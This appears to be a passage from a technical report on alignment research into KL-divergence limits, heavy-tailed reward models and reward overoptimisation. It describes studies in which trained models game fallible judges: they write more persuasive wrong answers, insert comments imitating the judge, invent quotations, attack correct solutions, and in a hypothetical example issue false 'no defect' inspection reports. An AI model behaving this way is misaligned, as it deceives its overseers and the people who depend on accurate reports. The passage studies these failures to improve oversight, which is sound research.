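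El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimising a measure too hard is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true goal, and finds that the relationship between them also matters. In one of its examples, the largest errors occur where the goal is least satisfied, so optimising the measure drives the goal's value to zero.

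### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail but another test was consistent with a light one.

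Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling score. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own outputs. The chat model's log probability for that sequence was about −1,340 nats. A policy that used it in 1% of answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead always give an answer from the top 1.6 in a million of the chat model's outputs.

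These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a practical problem for the two models, though the search covered only a tiny share of possible sequences. A light-tailed reward can still have harmful errors. In earlier experiments, optimising a reward model too far reduced true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because error and utility are not independent. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward.

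### Bounds that account for the tail

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives limits that still hold for many heavy-tailed rewards. It assumes that the probability of a reward with magnitude greater than x is at most 2 exp(−(x/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and θ measures how quickly the tail falls. A θ of 2 corresponds to a tail like the normal distribution's, 1 to an exponential tail, and anything below 1 allows a heavy tail. Power-law tails are too heavy to satisfy this assumption.

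Under this assumption, the average reward from best-of-n sampling grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), up to constants. Suppose rewards follow a Weibull distribution with θ = 1/2 and an average of 2. The best of 1,000 samples then has an average reward of 58, and the best of a million averages 209. The average grows faster than it would with a light tail, but it is finite for every n because best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it was.

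A limit on KL divergence doesn't by itself limit the average reward. Consider a policy that uses best-of-n for a fraction 1/ln n of its answers and the reference policy for the rest. Best-of-n has a divergence below ln n, so the mixture's divergence is below 1 nat for every n. With the same Weibull rewards, the mixture's average reward is 10 when n is a thousand, 17 when n is a million and 31 when n is a trillion, and it keeps growing with n. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of random mixture to show how KL-based bounds fail.

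The KL divergence does not capture this growth because a very large density ratio (the trained policy's probability for an output divided by the reference policy's) adds little to the average log ratio if the trained policy rarely writes the output. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) explains that bounding this average also bounds many ordinary expectations, but quantities dominated by rare events require Rényi divergences, which can give large ratios more weight. Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding a Rényi divergence of order greater than 1 also bounds the average reward for any positive θ.

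Best-of-n behaves better in the tail of the proxy reward, but this doesn't make its answers true. With 1,000 samples, 63% of the inspection reports are still false. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising an imperfect reward in this way eventually reduces true quality.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on artificially heavy-tailed rewards. They kept the sign of each score from a small reward model but raised its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which left the ranking of answers unchanged. They used scores from a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. These scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. However, raising rewards to a power also makes the largest ones much larger relative to the penalty, whose weight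 β was fixed at 1, so a weaker effective penalty may have caused part of the collapse.

A second experiment trained a model to find token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model would score highly. The reward model was not given the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A reward model that seems light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore produce more extreme scores when another model is trained to exploit it. A tail heavier than a normal distribution's may still be light by the formal definition, so the experiment doesn't show that the theorem's conditions hold.

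The theory of learning from heavy-tailed rewards is also incomplete. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for light-tailed noise and lists heavy-tailed settings as future work.

### Judges who score from 0 to 1

A judge who scores every answer from 0 to 1 can't produce a heavy-tailed reward. No output scores above 1, so moving 0.001% of the probability to the highest-scoring outputs raises the average by at most 0.00001. The catastrophic Goodhart theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to such a judge. (Some researchers use the term differently for bounded scores. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, call a reward between 0 and 1 heavy-tailed when many answers score close to the maximum.)

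The harm from false claims can have a heavy tail even if the judge's scores don't. A false report that leads to a $1 million repair and one that leads to a $1 billion explosion might both score 0.9. Exponential tilting then makes both more common by the same factor, so the average loss per false report stays at $10 million. The expected loss per report rises from $10,000 to $1.3 million at β = 0.1 and $9.6 million at β = 0.05, entirely because false reports become more common.

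A bounded judge and a fixed β also rule out the infinite losses in the worst-case theorem, provided the reference policy's expected loss is finite. Tilting can multiply an output's probability by at most exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so it can multiply the expected loss by at most the same factor. In the inspection example, R is 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the factor is 148 and the expected loss is at most $1.5 million per report, however heavy the tail of the loss distribution. If the judge uses the whole range from 0 to 1, the factor at β = 0.05 is about 485 million, so the bound offers little protection.

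Heavy-tailed harm also matters when a developer averages the divergence over many prompts. As in the earlier example of 100 inspections, a model with an average divergence of 0.07 nats can give a false report on one inspection in 100 every time. Suppose those false reports cover the most dangerous 1% of cracked vessels. If every vessel failure would cost the same, they would cause 1% of the loss that would result from false all-clears on all cracked vessels. If the costs followed an exponential distribution, the share would be 5.6%. Under a power law in which the probability of a cost above x falls as x^(−1.5), it would be 22%.

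A bounded judge would produce this pattern only if it preferred the false version most strongly for the most dangerous vessels. That could happen if the judge rewarded reports for avoiding expensive shutdowns and the most dangerous vessels were also the most expensive to shut down.

Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn that bounding can cause problems when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Similarly, an inspection judge that gives a score of 0 to a report whose errors would cost $1 million can't give a lower score to one whose errors would cost $1 billion.

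## What did a model do with a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats?

The model learned to say nothing. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They capped its total KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The teacher used much of that budget in the first few turns to switch to silence, and staying silent after that added little divergence.

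The experiment is probably the most direct test of a hard limit on total divergence, but it used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model now far less capable than newer ones. A conference on uncertainty in AI published the paper the following year, with the same abstract, as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. No replication seems to have appeared since.

### Close to the imitator, far from the people

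The calculations so far measure how far training moves a policy from its reference. But a language model starts out as an imitation of the people who wrote its training text, and the developer may be trusting those people's honesty. Cohen and colleagues use the example of a coin to show that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people being imitated.

Suppose a trusted person always lays a coin tails up, and an imitator that has watched this person gives heads a probability of 0.005. The person's divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes lays the coin heads up and the person never does.

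KL divergence can behave like this because, unlike an ordinary distance, it can be large between two policies that are each close to a third. It also depends on the order of the two policies. Pretraining minimises KL(people‖imitator), which is an average over what people write, so it barely changes if the imitator gives a little probability to something people never write.

In the inspection example, suppose the engineers whose reports the model imitates never write a false "no defect", while the reference policy writes it once in 1,000 reports. In pretraining, this error would appear as a divergence of only 0.001 nats. The best policy at β = 0.05 is then 6.4 nats from the reference, but its divergence from the engineers is infinite. If the engineers instead made the mistake once in a million reports, that divergence would be 13 nats, about twice the 6.4 nats in the developer's logs.

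### Why a careful imitator keeps unlikely behaviour possible

No finite set of observations can establish that people would never do something. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian estimate, gives a probability of 1/(n+2) that the next report will be false after n accurate reports. After 998 accurate reports, the estimate is one in 1,000, and a policy needs 6.9 nats to make the falsehood certain. After a million, about a thousand times as many, it needs 13.8 nats, only twice as much.

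Laplace's rule assumes that the next report resembles the earlier ones. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator has less relevant evidence. Cohen and colleagues study this case with an ideal predictor based on Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could produce the people's actions. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler explanations start with more weight, and the predictor updates the weights as it observes more actions.

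Their Theorem 1 shows that after an unprecedented event, for any reward target below the maximum, some policy can beat the target from then on while keeping its divergence from the imitator below a fixed bound. The bound depends on how much code it takes to describe the reward, the event and a number that sets the target. It doesn't depend on how long the policy keeps acting or how safe the imitated people were.

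The proof gives every program a twin. The twin behaves identically until the event happens, then switches to pursuing reward. If the twin is Δ bits longer, its starting weight is 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Both make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can favour the original. When the event arrives, the twins still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The density ratio can't exceed 2^Δ, and the divergence can't exceed Δ ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bit. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that still holds.)

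A policy can also wait for a suitable event. By the chain rule, imitating the reference until then uses none of the KL budget. More training data helps only as simple events occur and stop being unprecedented, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses time steps as the events. The trillionth time step, for example, is unprecedented until it arrives, but it can be described in a few symbols.

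The bound can be large relative to a single answer. If a twin needed 300 extra bytes of code, the bound would be about 1,660 nats. But it covers the policy's whole remaining lifetime, so over a million inspection reports it would average less than 0.002 nats per report.

A bigger weakness is that nobody can compute Solomonoff induction, and a neural network may not distribute its probability the same way. Cohen and colleagues defend Solomonoff induction as an idealisation of careful, open-minded reasoning. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Even for the ideal predictor, the theorem proves only that a high-reward policy exists within the bound. Whether that policy does harm depends on the reward, and Cohen and colleagues assume a reward so imperfect that nearly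 maximising it is dangerous.

### Building a hard limit into the model

The experiment tested whether an optimiser can also reach simple, uncharacteristic behaviour when its reference policy is a real language model. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the teacher's reference policy. DistilBERT, a small classifier, scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher tried to maximise the sum of these scores. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

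Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual KL penalty with a fixed weight. Once the model found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. But when they raised the weight enough to prevent this, the model never started to learn. The odds rule predicts this kind of difficulty, because a modest change in β can make a rare behaviour nearly universal.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in programming. In its experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on LeetCode problems and could exploit flaws in the reward. A larger KL weight reduced the exploitation, but mostly by preventing useful learning. The model's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its level before training.

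Cohen and colleagues therefore built the limit into the policy itself. They trained a single new layer that takes Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusts its next-token probabilities. One extra output of this layer sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use on the next token, initially a sixteenth. The code then blends the adjusted distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence matches that amount, if possible. After each token, it subtracts the token's log ratio from the budget. Under this design, the policy can't diverge further in exchange for more reward, as it can under a fixed β.

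Training lasted 6 million steps, and the budget rose gradually from zero to its final value over the first half. The researchers ran the experiment three times with 20 nats and four times with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others. The remaining 10-nat runs show what the model does with that budget when training succeeds, but they overstate how reliably training succeeds.

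### An early payment for silence

When the teacher's message was empty, the student's reply was usually empty too, and the classifier gave it a neutral score of 0.5. A cheerful reply could score higher, but it took up more of the transcript. Suppose an ordinary exchange uses 64 tokens and scores 0.9, while an empty one uses 8 and scores 0.5. Then 256 tokens can hold four ordinary exchanges, with a total score of 3.6, or 32 empty ones, with a total of 16.

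With 20 nats, the teacher settled into producing empty turns. It also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns and again added little divergence after the initial change. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or guarantee an empty turn every time, but it still used almost all of its budget to move towards empty turns, with moderate success. At both budgets, the first few turns accounted for a large share of the total divergence.

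Silence added little KL divergence after the first few turns, because Mixtral gives a blank turn a high probability once several have already occurred. Suppose it gives the first blank turn a probability of 1 in 100, the second 1 in 10, the third 1 in 2 and each later one 95%. A teacher that is silent for 23 turns then diverges by 4.6 + 2.3 + 0.7 nats over the first three and by only 1.0 nat over the remaining twenty, for a total of 8.6. If the probability had stayed at 1 in 100 for every turn, the total would have been 106 nats, far above either budget.

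The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts from the original model and the trained teachers. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first policy in each pair, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against original model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat teacher against original model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
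| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but a teacher who won't speak is easy to recognise, and the gaps are large. The 10-nat teacher lost to the original model about as often as the 20-nat teacher did, so halving the budget did little to protect quality.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the teacher's behavior had diverged further from that of real people than from Mixtral's. A policy that always does something its reference does once in 22,026 conversations has diverged by 10 nats. They doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations shows a teacher repeatedly saying nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat teacher diverged by more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, even though its budget limited its divergence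 from Mixtral to 10 nats.

This is a guess about the data, and the 10-nat teacher's partial success weakens it. If only half of its conversations fell into repeated silence, and it otherwise behaved like the people in the data, the divergence would exceed 10 nats only if fewer than one in two billion conversations in the data were like that. Web text may also contain worksheets and templates with blank lines for each speaker, which would make silence more common in the data than among actual teachers.

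The experiment supports part of the reasoning behind Theorem 1. Mixtral could already produce a simple behaviour, and the optimiser found and amplified it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm another step, the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple for that reason. Silence was probably close to optimal here, but its simplicity came from this particular classifier and conversation format.

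### Longer conversations on the same budget

The researchers then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same. This halved the average divergence available per token, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the 20-nat teacher and from 0.039 to 0.020 for the 10-nat teacher. Someone judging by that average would expect both teachers to behave more like the original model.

The share of turns in which the 10-nat teacher said nothing stayed about the same, while the 20-nat teacher's share rose. The 20-nat teacher was also silent more often in long conversations than the 10-nat teacher was in short ones, even though both had the same per-token allowance.

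The switch adds the same amount of divergence however many turns follow it. In the example with made-up probabilities, twenty more silent turns would raise the total only from 8.6 to 9.7 nats. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider total divergence instead of divergence per token.

The runs with longer conversations also had 3 million extra training steps, which may explain some of the increase in silence. Even so, the per-token average is a poor measure of safety, because it fell by half while the behaviour became no more normal.

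### From silence to a false claim

The teacher didn't deceive anyone. The classifier scored the student's mood, no reward depended on whether a statement was true, and a reader would notice the silence at once. The result is relevant to deception because a false claim such as "no defect" can add KL divergence in the same pattern, with most of it coming early and little more added as the model continues.

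A 10-nat budget is more than enough to make the one-in-a-thousand falsehood appear in every report, and 20 nats is enough to make something appear in every report that the reference model writes only once in 485 million.

However, a false report may be harder to sustain than silence, because each blank turn made the next one more likely, whereas the engineer's notes about the crack can prompt a correction. Even so, in the earlier example, where ten other places in the report had to support the falsehood, the consistent false report required 13.8 nats in total. A 10-nat budget would allow it 76% of the time, and a 20-nat budget would allow it every time.

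Training may also drift towards such low-KL changes without an explicit budget. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, 2026) found that on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own current outputs, tends towards the solution to a new task that has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. This tendency helps models keep their old skills, but it could also lead training to a one-sentence falsehood rather than a broader change in behaviour that earned the same reward.

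### Replies and later work

In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compares the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In both cases, an optimiser exploits a faulty score while staying within a small permitted distance. The commenter wonders whether a penalty could require text to look normal at several scales, from single tokens to a high-level summary. The commenter's reasoning is that strange outputs with a low divergence would have strange summaries.

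A summary would expose the silent teacher but probably not a false inspection report, because "no defect, return to service" also accurately summarizes most honest reports.

Another objection in the same discussion is that staying close to human behaviour stops being useful when people want an AI to do something they can't do themselves. Someone can recognise and reward a cure for malaria without being able to imagine taking the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also restrict superhuman ability.

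Their proposed remedy keeps the KL limit but changes the reference to the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator underestimates the probability of every action and, with the probability left over, asks a person for help. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead describes an agent that has learned to expect high rewards but assigns some probability to a huge loss, so it avoids unfamiliar plans. When its predicted reward falls too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

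Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own reward-seeking policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it. This addresses the unprecedented events that Theorem 1 relies on, although the proof again concerns an ideal Bayesian agent. It would offer less protection against a false all-clear in a routine inspection, because a mentor might already have written one by mistake, and the guarantee covers only events that no mentor has triggered.

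## Do models trained against fallible judges become convincingly wrong?

Models trained against fallible judges can become convincingly wrong. In one study, people approved more of a model's wrong answers after training than before. In another, a model's accuracy in mathematics fell while its judge's scores rose. Neither study reports a KL divergence, so the evidence that rewards from fallible judges can favour wrong answers is much stronger than the evidence on how many nats of divergence this takes.

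### A study with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both now several generations old. One, based on Llama 2, answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote Python programs for APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem.

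The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models. The general one had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. The task-specific one had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

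People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers approved | Minimum KL (nats) |
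|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.11 |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.12 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.07 |

Approval rose in all three experiments, but correctness barely improved. The fourth column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per experiment. False answers therefore became more persuasive without becoming much more common. Exponential tilting has the same effect when it favours the best-worded false answers over the rest.

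The evaluators' comments suggest that, after training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. They also suggest that the programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

Wen and colleagues report neither a KL weight nor a measured divergence in the paper or its appendices, but the approval rates imply a minimum. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the wrong answers from before and after training must be at least as large as the divergence between the two approval rates, which the last column gives in nats. The actual divergence was almost certainly far larger, but in principle about a tenth of a nat is enough to make people accept 70% of wrong answers instead of 47%.

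When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, correctness improved and the approval of wrong answers rose much less. This supports the idea that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

### The missing passages

The question-answering results are weaker evidence than they first appear. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found from the training code that the model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. They used GPT-4o to assess whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated 89% of training examples and 86% of validation examples as insufficient. The reward models received none of the passage during training, so they couldn't check the answers against it.

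The trained model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In the reruns by Chandna and colleagues, it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. A judge who can't see the passage can still prefer a better argument, so the reward depended on how convincing the argument was.

The critics then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, asked for reasoning before the answer, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

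In a further test, they kept the newer model and prompts but again removed most of the passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but it isn't enough to make accuracy fall. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, which is more than this test supports.

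In their response, the original researchers say that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long document. This setup reasonably represents the pharmacist's judge, who can't do a literature search, but poorly represents a judge who has the evidence.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Training had cut off the problem description in roughly a third of programming tasks, but they would be somewhat surprised if this and a limit on program length explained most of the programming result. The programming experiment is therefore the better evidence that ordinary training can make wrong answers more convincing. They also say they retuned the KL penalty for their new model, but they don't report its value in their post.

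### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the same problem with much stronger models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which stayed fixed. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

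Reward and accuracy both rose at first, but accuracy then peaked and fell while reward kept rising. The judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model had learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

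In the debate version, a critic read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The same model played solver and critic under different prompts. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The judge remained accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed close to it.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
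|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain was about two percentage points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistical method overstates how certain this result is. They consider the stable accuracy more important in practice. Without correct answers, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training to get the peak accuracy.

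Kenton and colleagues describe their training algorithm as proprietary and report neither a KL penalty nor a measured divergence, which makes the stable accuracy harder to interpret. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and used only half of each batch for solutions, so the solver may have moved less from its starting point by any given step, which could explain some of the delay in reward hacking. The higher peak is better evidence than the delay that the critic improved the reward, because a solver that followed the same path more slowly would have reached the same peak.

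A related test started from a less honest model, a solver that the researchers had instructed to give wrong answers. Early in training, it sometimes revealed the instruction by mistake. Training raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. The judge initially gave correct solutions higher rewards than deliberate errors, so training favoured correct solutions even though the starting model rarely wrote them.

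### How a critic changes the reward gap

A critic can lower Δ, the extra reward for a false report, but it doesn't change how often the reference policy writes one. In the inspection example, making half the reports false therefore still takes 2.76 nats of KL divergence.

Suppose a critic reads each inspection report, and the judge gives a false report 0 instead of 0.9 if the critic exposes it. Accurate reports still score 0.4. If the critic exposes any given false report with probability e, that report's average reward is 0.9(1−e), so

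Δ = 0.9(1−e) − 0.4

The table applies the odds rule at β = 0.05.

| Chance of exposure | Average reward for a false report | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 96% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 78% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 38% |
| 30% | 0.63 | 9.1% |
| 40% | 0.54 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.27% |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.045% |

Even a critic that misses half of false reports cuts the falsehood rate from 96% to 0.27%. True reports earn more reward on average than false ones once the critic exposes more than 56% of false reports, so at 60%, training makes false reports rarer than they were under the reference policy. Small improvements in the critic, like small changes in β, have large effects because the reward gap is inside an exponential.

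Under a fixed KL limit, narrowing the reward gap between false and accurate reports isn't enough to stop the false ones. At 50% exposure, a false report still gets 0.05 more reward than an accurate one. A policy that is allowed 2.76 nats of divergence, and can't raise its reward by diverging in any other way, will therefore write false reports half the time.

The table also assumes that every false report is equally likely to be exposed. Suppose instead that the critic always exposes half of them and never exposes the other half, perhaps because those include an invented measurement that the critic can't check. The average exposure rate is still 50%, but the falsehood rate is now 92%, because tilting amplifies the reports that the critic never exposes. Testing a critic on a sample of the reference policy's errors can therefore make it seem far more protective than it is.

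A critic that keeps training could learn to expose the false reports that spread in this way. Kenton and colleagues found that critics not trained alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than those with no critic. Other researchers aren't sure joint training is necessary, and one group expects forthcoming work to show that a fixed critic can do better.

Finding an error is also easier than convincing a judge of it. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do this reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were inconsistent or hard to change. The exposure rate in the calculation is the chance that the judge accepts a valid criticism, so it can be much lower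 than the rate at which the critic detects errors.

The judge's ability also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, accuracy held up better with a critic than without one, and better still when the solver could also write a rebuttal.

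### Critics that mislead the judge

The critic is rewarded by the same fallible judge, so it too can learn to exploit the judge. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics with no length limit wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed.

The researchers therefore penalised criticisms longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. With these limits, the solver's accuracy remained stable, but the critic still relied partly on bold text, capital letters and complaints about the wording of problems. It often invented quotations from the solution when it faced the weakened judge. Even when its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, it rarely did so late in training, because attacking them earned more reward. A short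 limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found more severe exploitation in a similar experiment. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to school competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. Solutions became more accurate than without a critic. But in the longer of the two debate formats, where the critic had a second turn, the judge began rejecting many more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution in its first turn and attacked it in its second.

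These results come from one run of each method, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts. They don't report KL divergence. Kenton and colleagues suggest the two studies differ partly because the Qwen model could solve most of its problems at the start, whereas their own model had more to learn.

A critic reduces falsehood less when it also discredits accurate reports. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to give a score of 0 to half of all inspection reports, whether they are false or accurate. Average rewards fall to 0.45 for false reports and 0.2 for accurate ones, and the gap narrows from 0.5 to 0.25. This is equivalent to doubling β from 0.05 to 0.1, so the falsehood rate is 13%. The critic that exposes half of the false reports and doesn't affect the scores of accurate ones lowers the rate to 0.27%.

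The same reasoning helps to explain how the solutions in Wells and colleagues' experiment could improve while the judge got worse. Even if the judge rejects most solutions, the reward still favours correct ones as long as the judge rejects them less often than wrong ones. A developer who cares only about the solver may accept this, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton largely do, since they discard the critic after training. But if harsh language makes the judge equally likely to reject every solution, the reward no longer favours correct ones.

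Researchers have also trained debaters mainly to help the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes earlier work in which each debater had to defend an assigned answer to a QuALITY question, whether or not it was right. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported that this training made the judge more accurate. A better judge should narrow the reward gap, but that experiment didn't test whether the training also makes a model's own answers more truthful.

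### True quality as divergence grows

Research on overoptimisation does measure divergence. Researchers use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers. They fit a smaller proxy reward model to those labels, optimise a policy against the proxy and track the gold score as the policy diverges from its starting point.

The best-known experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used GPT-3 models, a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold score first rose with divergence and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted the change in gold score well:

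Best-of-n: d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold past the peak, the gain disappears once the divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, or about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to about 10 nats.

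Adding a KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same. It therefore worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If the result holds more widely, a KL penalty can keep a policy from diverging past the point where the gold score peaks, but it doesn't make the divergence it allows any more likely to improve true quality.

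Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar gold score, so the same number of nats can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation. Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL alone, because some changes add divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. Falsely reporting "no defect" is one such targeted change.

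*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. Discouraging long answers changed the curve but didn't prevent the fall.

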